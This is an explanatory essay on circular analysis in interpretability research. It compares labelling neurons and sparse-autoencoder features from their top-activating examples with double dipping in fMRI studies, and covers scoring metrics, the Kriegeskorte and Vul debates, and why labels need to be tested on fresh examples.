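# Circular analysis in labelling neurons and features from their strongest activations

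## How a neuron or feature gets its label

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and training does not specify what any of them means. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One of their most common methods is to take a single number inside the network, collect the inputs on which it is largest, and name it after what those inputs have in common, such as "legal terms" or "words beginning with w". The method takes little work and its results often look convincing. It is also open to an error that neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to arrive at a conclusion and then to prove it.

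### Neurons, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active on an input when its value is positive. A direction is a weighted sum of several positions, so it also gives one number per token. A unit is anything inside a network that gives one number per input and can be labelled, and that number is the unit's activation.

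Neurons are already part of the network, but many don't fit a single label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network used to find such directions, learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few active components out of many. Each component is a feature. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

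In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the activation of feature *i* on an activation vector *x* is

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. A negative offset keeps the feature at zero until the weighted sum is large enough. The same weights then rebuild the vector, $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$, and training minimises

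$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared term grows when the copy is poor. The sum grows when many features are active at once, and the constant α sets the sum's weight.

An invented example shows how a neuron, a direction and a feature differ. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a feature has weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −2. On the token "verdict", the neurons take the values 3 and 4. The direction with the same weights has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, and the feature adds the offset to get 5.0 − 2 = 3.0.

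| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verdict | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| judge | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| goal | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| lawsuit | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Neuron 1 activates most strongly on "goal" and next most strongly on "verdict", which suggests no obvious name. The feature activates most strongly on "verdict" and "judge", and most readers would call it "legal words". But it also activates weakly on "goal" and not at all on "lawsuit".

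### From top examples to a label

Researchers usually label a unit from its top examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. To find them, a researcher runs a corpus, a large body of text, through the network, records the unit's activation on every token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. The researcher then reads the first ten or twenty passages, with the activating tokens marked, looks for what they share, and writes it down in a phrase or a sentence or two. This text is the label, which is also called an explanation or a description.

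van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used a typical recent set-up. They ran 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each through two language models, took the ten passages on which each feature was most active, and had Google's Gemini Flash write the label. Not every feature had ten. In the larger of the two models, a strict demand for ten activating passages would have removed about half of the features, so some labels rested on fewer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, depart from the usual procedure: they show the labelling model 40 passages from across the unit's range of activation, weak ones included.

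The practice came to language models from image networks, where the top examples are pictures. Some neurons in those networks also respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years people examined the top examples themselves. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). In its announcement, OpenAI said it automated the work because manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A few months later, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to sparse-autoencoder features.

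OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote labels similar to a human's. Whether a person or a model reads the passages therefore matters less than it did, but the label still depends just as much on which passages are chosen.

### Three ways to score a label

A label is a guess that needs to be checked. There are thousands or millions of units, so researchers use a second language model, called the scorer, to do the checking. The scorer is given the label but not the unit's activations, and the score measures how well it can predict those activations.

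Simulation is the oldest of the three standard scores and comes from Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts the unit's activation on each token of a passage, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

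Here $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the two averages. A score of 1 means perfect prediction up to a change of scale, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means the predictions tend to be higher where the true activations are lower. In the invented example, a scorer given the label "legal words" might predict 10 for "verdict", "judge" and "lawsuit" and 0 for "goal" and "rain". The correlation with the feature's true activations would be 0.56.

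That would be a good result by the standards of real units. Cunningham and colleagues list features in the order they appear in the autoencoder, and the first five scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8.

Simulation is also expensive because the scorer must predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, it costs about $18,700 per 100,000 features, or $3,600 with a shortcut that is unavailable for many commercial models. Their two replacements, detection and fuzzing, cost $588 and $676. They also moved away from simulation because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so distinguishing the passages where it activates from those where it does not captures most of what there is to predict.

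In detection the scorer reads the label and a handful of whole passages, and answers for each passage whether it activates the unit. Fuzzing works on tokens. Each passage arrives with some tokens marked, in some cases those on which the unit really is active and in others the wrong ones, and the scorer answers whether all the marked tokens fit the label. Both tests end in a count of right and wrong answers, which balanced accuracy turns into a score:

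$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

In detection, true positives (TP) are activating passages that the scorer accepts, and false negatives (FN) are activating passages that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are non-activating passages that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are non-activating passages that it accepts. Fuzzing replaces activating passages with correctly marked ones and non-activating passages with wrongly marked ones. The formula averages the success rates on the two groups, so a scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.5 regardless of the groups' relative sizes.

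Papers report much the same quantity as balanced accuracy under other names. Paulo and colleagues report plain accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy in their test because they use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. van der Ben and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the scorer rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one (ties count half). This also equals balanced accuracy when the scorer answers only yes or no. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, as using the share of correct answers. That share matches balanced accuracy only if the two groups are the same size.

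The three scores can disagree sharply about one label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about formal tone. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could recognise a suitable verb when a word such as "is" was marked, but it could not reliably pick out whole passages that activated the feature, because such verbs occur almost everywhere and the label was too vague about when the feature activates. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address mattered.

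Feldhus and Kopf object that the scorer in simulation is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at guessing patterns as well as the quality of the label. The same objection applies to detection and fuzzing.

### Precision and recall

A label can miss inputs that activate the unit or cover inputs that don't, and none of the three scores separates these two errors. A label's precision is the share of the unit's activations that the label fits, and its recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. In the invented example, the feature is active on three tokens and "legal words" fits two of them, so precision is two thirds. The label fits three tokens in total, and the feature is active on two of them but not on "lawsuit", so recall is also two thirds.

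These definitions treat the unit as a detector of whatever the label names. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the label as a classifier of inputs, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall.

If the scorer's judgement decides whether a label fits, the first fraction in the formula for balanced accuracy is the label's precision on the test passages, meaning the share of activating passages that the label fits. The formula does not include recall, the share of passages fitting the label on which the unit activates, so a label can have a good detection score and very poor recall. Suppose the scorer accepts 90 of 100 activating passages and 2 of 100 silent ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Suppose also that the unit activates on one passage in a thousand, which is more often than most features, since Paulo and colleagues note that most are active on less than 0.1 per cent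 of the data. In a million passages, the label then fits 900 on which the unit is active and 19,980 on which it is silent, so recall is 900 out of 20,880, or about 4 per cent. The detection score misses this because silent passages make up only half of the test material but nearly all of ordinary text.

### Two claims under one label

A researcher who labels a unit X may be making the narrow claim that the unit's strongest activations are about X, or the wide claim that the unit activates where X is present and not where X is absent. In the invented example, the narrow claim holds for "legal words", but the wide claim fails on "goal" and "lawsuit".

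Top examples are direct evidence only for the narrow claim about what activates a feature strongly, but labels are usually worded as the wide claim about what it detects. For example, van der Ben and colleagues told Gemini Flash that the feature "activates strongly" on the texts provided, then asked what concept or pattern it "detects". Occasionally a label separates the two claims. One of the five labels from Cunningham and colleagues gives the number 5 but also includes the feature's moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. Without that addition, the label would still describe the strongest activations but would omit the weaker ones.

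OpenAI made only the narrow claim about a label that scores 0.8, saying that it accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the wide claim on the same GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether a neuron activates on all inputs that refer to the concept in its label (recall) and only on those inputs (precision). Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates. The two results are compatible because a label can describe a neuron's strongest activations well and the rest of its activity badly.

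Whether a user needs the narrow or the wide claim depends on the use. One use Bricken and colleagues hope for is monitoring a network for the activation of particular features. If an alarm goes off only at very high activations, the narrow claim may be enough to identify what triggered it, but it doesn't ensure that X is absent when the alarm stays off. An alarm that counts every activation needs the wide claim in full.

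The choice of test passages determines which of the claims a score measures. According to Paulo and colleagues, the standard practice for simulation is to mix the strongest passages with random ones. In the invented example, the correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.88 when the test uses only two strong tokens, "verdict" and "judge", and one unrelated token, "rain". The label and feature are unchanged, but this test omits the two tokens on which the wide claim fails.

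## Circular analysis in neuroscience

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers usually pick out the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying and analyse those more closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) argued that much of this closer analysis was invalid because researchers used the same measurements to pick the voxels and to analyse them.

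### The definition

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select something and to test it when the test result is not independent of the selection under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect in question does not exist. Using data twice is wrong only if the selection would push the test result in some direction even without the effect.

The upward bias comes from noise. Each measurement is a true effect plus noise, so a researcher who keeps the voxels with the largest values selects both large true effects and noise that happened to raise the values. An estimate from the same data includes that noise, which would not recur if the researcher measured the voxels again.

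Kriegeskorte and colleagues also count weighting and sorting as forms of selection. In the simulation most similar to labelling a unit from its top examples, they sorted pure noise. They gave each of 500 simulated recording channels a random response to each of four conditions, then grouped the channels by the condition with the largest response. Each group's average response peaked sharply at the condition used to define the group, and the peaks were highly statistically significant.

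The largest of four independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 1.03. The other three average −0.34, because the expected values of all four must sum to zero. A group of 125 channels would therefore show an illusory peak of about 1.03, with a standard error of 0.06. Fresh random responses from the same channels would average about zero in every condition.

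It is harder to see whether a selection and a test are independent when they use different quantities. Suppose a researcher selects voxels that respond strongly to conditions A and B together, then tests whether they respond more to A than to B. The selection uses the sum A + B and the test uses the difference A − B. Such weighted sums of responses are called contrasts. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, meaning that their products add up to zero, and some researchers have taken this as proof of independence. But if $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$ are a voxel's average responses over $n_A$ and $n_B$ measurements, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then

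$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{A}+\hat{B},\; \hat{A}-\hat{B}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{A}) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat{B}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A} - \frac{1}{n_B}\right).$$

This is zero only when the two conditions have equally many measurements. If A has more, the average for B is noisier, so the selected voxels tend to be those with upward noise in B, and A − B comes out too low. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked this on 200,000 series of random numbers, keeping the 1 per cent with the highest A + B. A − B was unbiased in a balanced design, but became biased when one condition had more repetitions or when the noise at one moment depended on the noise at others, as it does in fMRI.

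### Two forms of selection bias

Selection can mislead even when every reported number is correct. A researcher might choose the ten most striking cells out of a thousand, measure them again, and report the new results accurately. Readers who assume the ten are typical will be wrong about the other 990. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this selective reporting of accurate results and compare it to including only some of one's photographs in a report.

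In the other form of bias, the numbers are wrong because the selection has distorted the estimates and invalidated the tests. They compare this to retouching the photographs, though they add that most researchers do it inadvertently. Their paper is about this distortion, which fresh data removes without correcting the bias from selective reporting. Analysing every location and reporting all the results reduces the reporting bias, but they doubt that it has a full solution.

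### Decoding a task from random numbers

For their first demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The viewers judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The aim was to find out whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reflects the object's category, the task, or both. The usual method is to train a classifier, a program that predicts the condition from the pattern of activity across voxels. Random guessing between two conditions gives 50 per cent accuracy, so reliably higher accuracy means that the pattern contains information about the conditions.

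They first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in the region that responded differently to any two conditions at p < 0.001. They divided the data only after this selection, with odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. They then averaged each condition's activity pattern within each half. For each pair of conditions, the classifier matched each test pattern to the training pattern it correlated with more strongly. They ran the same procedure on randomly generated numbers, and repeated both analyses with voxels selected independently of the test data.

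| Data | What the classifier decodes | Voxels selected with all runs | Voxels selected independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Object category | above 90% | about 75% |
| Brain scans | Task | above 90% | chance |
| Random numbers | Either | similarly high | chance |

The researchers had used the even runs to help choose the voxels, so these runs were not a proper held-out test, even though the classifier never trained on them. Among many noisy voxels, a few will by chance respond more strongly to the same condition in both halves of the data, and the selection step picks them out. Accuracy on the even runs then partly measures the consistency that the researchers selected for.

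The circular analysis gave figures above 90 per cent for both category and task information, so a reader could not have told from them which effect was real. Without the circularity, the figure for category information fell to 75 per cent, which was still significantly above chance, and the apparent task information disappeared.

Testing a classifier on its own training data is the extreme form of circular analysis. With 100 voxels and 100 activity patterns, a linear classifier can almost always separate two conditions perfectly, even in pure noise, because it has a free weight for every voxel. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no systems neuroscience study that had made this mistake, and researchers in the field widely understood the danger. Selecting voxels also fits weights to the data, but restricts them to 0 and 1, and researchers were less likely to recognise it as fitting.

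### A real region and a false difference

The first demonstration used a loose threshold for selecting voxels, with no correction for the number of tests. The second shows that a strict threshold does not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels over 200 time points, with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to A and B and did not respond to C or D. They added noise and then smoothed the data, which is a common step in analysing real scans.

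They then looked for voxels that responded more to A than to D, setting the threshold so that the chance of a false cluster anywhere in the volume was below 5 per cent. The map correctly marked the active block. They averaged the voxels in the marked region and tested A − B, whose true value was zero. In 100 repetitions, the difference was significant 20 times at the 0.05 level and 9 times at the 0.01 level, whereas a correct test would have produced about 5 and 1.

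The trouble lies at the edge of the region, where noise decides which voxels pass the threshold. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all conditions, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{A}-\hat{D},\; \hat{A}-\hat{B}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{A}),$$

which gives a correlation of one half between the two contrasts under the null hypothesis. A voxel that passes because its response to A happens to be too high brings the same error into the comparison of A with B. When the researchers used independent data to define the region, the false difference disappeared.

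In this simulation the region was really active, and a valid test had identified it. The correction for multiple tests supports the claim that there is activity somewhere, but it does not guarantee the region's exact outline or prevent distortion in later measurements inside it. The distortion was smaller than in the first demonstration. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that selecting a single connected region allows less fitting to noise than selecting scattered voxels, and they expect larger distortions when researchers select from more channels or noisier ones.

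### The survey of papers from 2008

To estimate how common the practice was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They found at least one non-independent selective analysis in 57 of them (42 per cent). Another 20 papers (14 per cent) gave too little detail about their methods to judge.

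They counted any paper with at least one circular analysis, even if its main claim rested on something else, so they did not conclude that the 57 main claims were false. They also had no way to measure the distortions, which might be small in many cases. The survey therefore measures how often papers in five leading journals used circular analysis, and wrong findings could be much less common.

They suggested that the practice had spread because it makes results more appealing. Selection usually makes results look more like the hypothesis that guided it, so circularity is "the error that beautifies results". Authors, reviewers and editors like clean results, so they have little reason to object.

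### The recommended policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask whether they need to select voxels at all. They can instead test every voxel and correct for the number of tests. Without that correction, 18,000 tests of pure noise at p < 0.001 would produce about 18 false positives.

If researchers need to select data, they should show that the selection could not bias the result under the null hypothesis. One way is to define a region from anatomy alone, so that the measured activity does not affect the choice. Another is to select with one contrast and test with a second that is demonstrably independent of the first. If researchers can show independence, they should use all their data for the analysis, because splitting it would only reduce precision.

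Otherwise, researchers should select with one part of the data and test with another, and the two parts must have independent noise. Putting alternate brain images into different sets would not achieve this, because images taken a few seconds apart share noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend keeping whole scanning runs together, for example by putting odd runs in one set and even runs in the other.

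Cross-validation wastes less data. With ten runs, a researcher could select voxels and train a classifier on eight, test on the remaining two, and repeat this until each run has served once as test data. In every round, or fold, the researcher has to select the voxels again using only that fold's training runs. The chosen voxels will differ from fold to fold, which is inconvenient, but choosing them once from all ten runs would repeat the mistake of the first demonstration.

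A researcher who cannot divide the data can use two weaker options. They can simulate how the selection affects the result and correct for it, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published example of this. As a last resort, they can clearly label the affected results as circular. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also advise running the whole analysis, including the selection, on random data. If this produces a false effect, the analysis has a problem, but the absence of one does not prove the analysis sound.

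Splitting the data reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that the first part of the data is needed to arrive at a specific hypothesis, and that testing a more general one would usually take more data for the same power. If even the most powerful correct analysis is too weak, they say, researchers should collect more data or accept the null hypothesis.

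### The dispute over high correlations

A louder argument had already begun in social neuroscience. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked why researchers so often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. An early version circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

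Their suspicion started from the reliability of the measurements, meaning how well a measure agrees with itself on repetition. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation that one can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) estimates the reliability of personality scales at no more than 0.8 and that of fMRI measures at about 0.7. With those reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would give an expected correlation of only about 0.74.

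Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their reported correlations between brain activity and personality measures. They received replies about 53 articles, 28 of which had used the same circular method. These studies correlated every voxel's activity with the personality measure across subjects, kept the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues also simulated 1,000 experiments using this method, each with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of noise. The selected voxels still showed very high correlations and produced convincing scatterplots.

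In an example from outside neuroscience, they searched 3,315 stocks and kept the ones that best matched the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island in Alaska. The temperature had a correlation of −0.87 with those stocks over ten trading days.

The critics accepted that selection inflates such correlations but disputed how much and whether it mattered. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, described the search across the whole brain as a valid single-step method for finding regions with reliable correlations. They argued that researchers drew their conclusions from that search and reported the correlation only to describe what they had found. They estimated the inflation at about 0.12, which they considered modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*,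 called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said it amounted to two points the field already knew, one of them the need to account for multiple testing.

In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation is not zero, but argued that researchers had also made claims about how large the correlations were. One group had written that activity in a brain region explained 74 per cent of the variance in a bodily sensitivity, compared with 16 per cent for a questionnaire. The 74 per cent figure came from a circular analysis.

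They also rejected the estimate of 0.12, which came from comparing the average circular correlation with the average independent one. The inflation varies between studies with the number of subjects, the number of voxels, the noise and the true effect, so an average can't be used to correct a particular result. They had heard of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 with independent data, reducing the variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent. One case isn't enough to estimate the typical size of the error, but it shows that a substantial correlation can remain after a large correction.

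The reply also addressed sample size. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager had objected that the noise simulation used only 10 subjects, whereas the average study had 18, and that pure noise seldom produces a correlation of 0.8 with 18 subjects. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting correlations of that size had 12 subjects on average and never more than 16. Another commentator, Yarkoni, blamed small samples more than circularity. Vul and colleagues accepted that the two problems combine, because chance correlations are larger in small samples and selection then picks out the largest. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 that they collected, 66 came from circular analyses.

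*Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Lazar, 2009) identified the error as a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Vul and colleagues traced one instance to 1950, when the psychologist Edward Cureton selected test questions that seemed to predict an outcome and then used the same data to check the finished test. The test appeared highly valid even though the outcome was random, and Cureton dismissed such figures as "Baloney!"

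### What the critics later agreed on

About a year after the first papers, five participants in the dispute, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and Vul, compared their views in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular analysis was a problem in neuroscience, that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. They still disagreed about whether papers should ever print such estimates, even with a warning.

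The five also discussed what makes data independent. New runs from the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about the population needs data from different people. Nichols doubted that researchers could always do this, and objected to requiring "double experiments", one to locate an effect and another to measure it.

Vul and Nichols had only impressions of how common circular analysis was. Vul guessed that one third to one half of published fMRI papers contained some slight distortion. Nichols thought that circularity caused few false positives but often biased estimates of effect size. A later count comparable to the 2008 survey is hard to find, so it is unclear whether the practice has become rarer.

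Larger studies suggest that the early correlations were too high. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of 884 people in which the largest correlation between resting brain activity and personality was 0.27. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* repeatedly drew samples of 26 to 1,000 people from a large data set and recalculated the correlation between brain activity and memory. The correlation varied widely in small samples, even changing sign, and stabilized only in samples of more than about 500. These results fit Yarkoni's explanation as well as Vul's, because small samples and circular selection both inflate published correlations.

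## Why confirming a label on its own top examples proves little

Suppose a researcher sees that most of a unit's ten top examples mention courts and labels the unit "legal terms". The researcher then checks the label against the same ten examples and finds that it fits most of them. This looks like the brain-imaging mistake of choosing voxels and then measuring the effect in them from the same scans. But a network differs from a brain in a scanner, so we need an argument to show that the two errors are the same.

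### The argument step by step

The case against the check has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers choose the examples because the unit's activation on them is high.
2. They choose the label because it fits those examples.
3. They test the label by looking at whether it fits those examples.
4. A label chosen in this way would fit them even if the unit had no single meaning.
5. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the unit has the meaning in the label.

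Researchers select top examples for their high activation, then prompt a labelling model to write a label that fits them. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) prompts its model for topics and concepts that the strongest examples "share in common". EleutherAI, a research group that publishes labelling tools, tells its model to look for patterns, "if there are any", then write down general shared features and finish with an explanation.

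Some researchers then test the label on the same examples, while others do not. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), GPT-4o writes a label from eight top passages, then predicts the activations on four top passages and four random ones. Half of this test is circular if the four top passages come from the original eight, but none of it is if they are the next four in the ranking. Readers also make a circular check, without any score, when they find a published label convincing because it fits the top examples shown below it, since those examples produced the label.

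Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades sparse-autoencoder features against standards from several sciences, accepts that a feature's strongest examples confirm its label but calls the confirmation circular, because researchers derived the label from those examples. It applies the same objection to attempts at refutation. If only the feature's failure to activate on deceptive text would count against the label "deception", then examples chosen for their activation can hardly count against it.

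An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the support, and a ratio of 1 means no support. If a label is bound to fit the examples it was written from, whatever the unit does, the ratio is 1. The argument therefore depends on how easily people find a fitting label when the examples have no real pattern.

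### Patterns in random sentences

Take ten sentences at random, with no unit involved, and a reader who knows 50 patterns to look for, such as a date, a question or a mention of sport. Each pattern occurs in 5 per cent of sentences, independently of the others. The reader accepts a pattern as the label if at least three of the ten sentences share it. For a single pattern, the chance of this is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.0115.$$

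With 50 patterns to choose from, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0115)^{50} \approx 0.44.$$

The reader therefore finds a label in about 44 per cent of random sets. That label always passes a check against the same ten sentences, because the reader chose it for fitting them. It passes a check against ten fresh random sentences only about 1.2 per cent of the time, the same as any pattern fixed beforehand.

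Now suppose the sentences are the top examples of a unit that does respond to the pattern, and 80 per cent of such sentences contain it. The label would pass on ten fresh top examples more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Passing the fresh test is about 87 times as likely for this unit as for random sentences, so it is strong evidence. Passing the old test is certain in both cases and adds nothing. Finding a label is weak evidence, because it is only about 2.3 times as likely for this unit, where it is nearly certain, as for random sentences, where the chance is 44 per cent. The top examples therefore carry some information, which is why the circular check proves little rather than nothing. But the researcher has already used that information to find the label.

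Real labels can be more flexible than this. Some join two patterns with "or", which makes a spurious fit much more likely. In about 90 per cent of random sets of ten sentences, some pair of patterns together covers at least four of the sentences. A pair chosen beforehand would do so in only about 1.2 per cent of sets.

Labelling prompts can also make labels based on chance patterns less likely. The prompt in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes texts on which the feature is silent and instructs the model to rule out any topic that appears in them. If the reader in the invented example did this with ten silent sentences, a chance pattern would survive about 60 per cent of the time, and the share of random sets with a label would fall from 44 to 29 per cent. This helps, but the silent sentences were used to choose the label, so they can't serve as an independent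 test of it either.

### How far the comparison with fMRI holds

Interpretability researchers already borrow warnings from neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon's brain. The paper lists non-independent analyses among the things that went wrong in brain imaging, but it mainly compares the salmon result to interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The comparison between double dipping and checking a label on its own examples is narrower, and the two practices differ in one large way.

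In fMRI, the distortion comes from measurement noise, and a network has almost none. Running the same sentence through it again produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. When a researcher ranks 10,000 passages by a unit's activation, the top ten really are the ten on which the unit is most active. "Eight of the ten strongest passages mention courts" is then a fact about those 10,000 passages, with no noise to overfit.

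A label can overfit when it is meant to apply to other text. A different 10,000 passages would have produced a different top ten. Like noise in a scan, properties that the first ten share by accident help determine the label but would not recur in a new sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view of interpretability in general, treating explanations as estimates from a finite record of a network's activity and asking researchers to report how uncertain those estimates are.

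Kriegeskorte and colleagues require the two sets of data to have independent noise, but allow them to share the same subject, experiment and true effects. By that standard, new passages can test a label even though they come from the same corpus and pass through the same network, but rerunning the old passages cannot. Another passage from the same document, or a copy of the same web page, is also a poor test because it shares accidental wording with the original, much as scans taken a few seconds apart share noise.

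Searching over possible labels also causes overfitting, and this is harder to correct for than in fMRI. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, anyone who finds and tests an effect in the same data has to work out how likely the same search would be to find an equally strong effect in pure noise. Researchers who map a whole brain can do this because they know how many places they tested. In the random-sentence example, the probability is 44 per cent, but we can calculate it only because the list is fixed at 50 patterns. Nobody has a list of all the phrases that a person or a language model might have accepted as a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when the data do not single out one explanation, a larger and more complex set of candidates makes a spurious one more likely. Without a count of the candidates, researchers can't make the usual correction for multiple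 tests, so the simplest remedy is to test the label on fresh examples.

Limiting a label's length also leaves less room to fit coincidences in the examples, just as selecting one connected region does in fMRI. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a prompt that limits labels to one to eight words. It also includes an instruction to prefer the simplest feature at the right level of detail, which improved performance significantly.

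Interpretability researchers have less excuse than neuroscientists for testing a label on the examples that produced it, because they can usually run more text through the network easily, while a neuroscientist needs more scanner time to collect fresh data. The brain-imaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) already blocks a result if the same data both define a brain region and test the effect in it, unless the researcher supplies an independent source for the region. To apply the same check to labels, a tool would only need to record which passages the labelling model had read.

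The error therefore has the same structure in both cases, but the inflated results in fMRI cannot be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

### Labelling as exploration

Some researchers would reply that they never meant the top examples as a test, only as a source of ideas for the label. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept this kind of exploration, since a specific hypothesis has to come from somewhere. They even allow authors to draw a figure by hand to illustrate a hypothesis. They object to figures presented as evidence when selection has distorted the results, and they apply this objection to descriptions as well as to significance tests. By the same standard, a researcher may print ten passages under a label to show what it means, but not to show that it is correct.

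The reply works as long as everyone remembers that the label is a hypothesis. This is hard to ensure once labels go into a public database or a monitoring tool, where a user who sees "deception" beside a feature has no reason to suspect that the label is untested. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples, which risked "illusory progress" and had already caused it in some cases.

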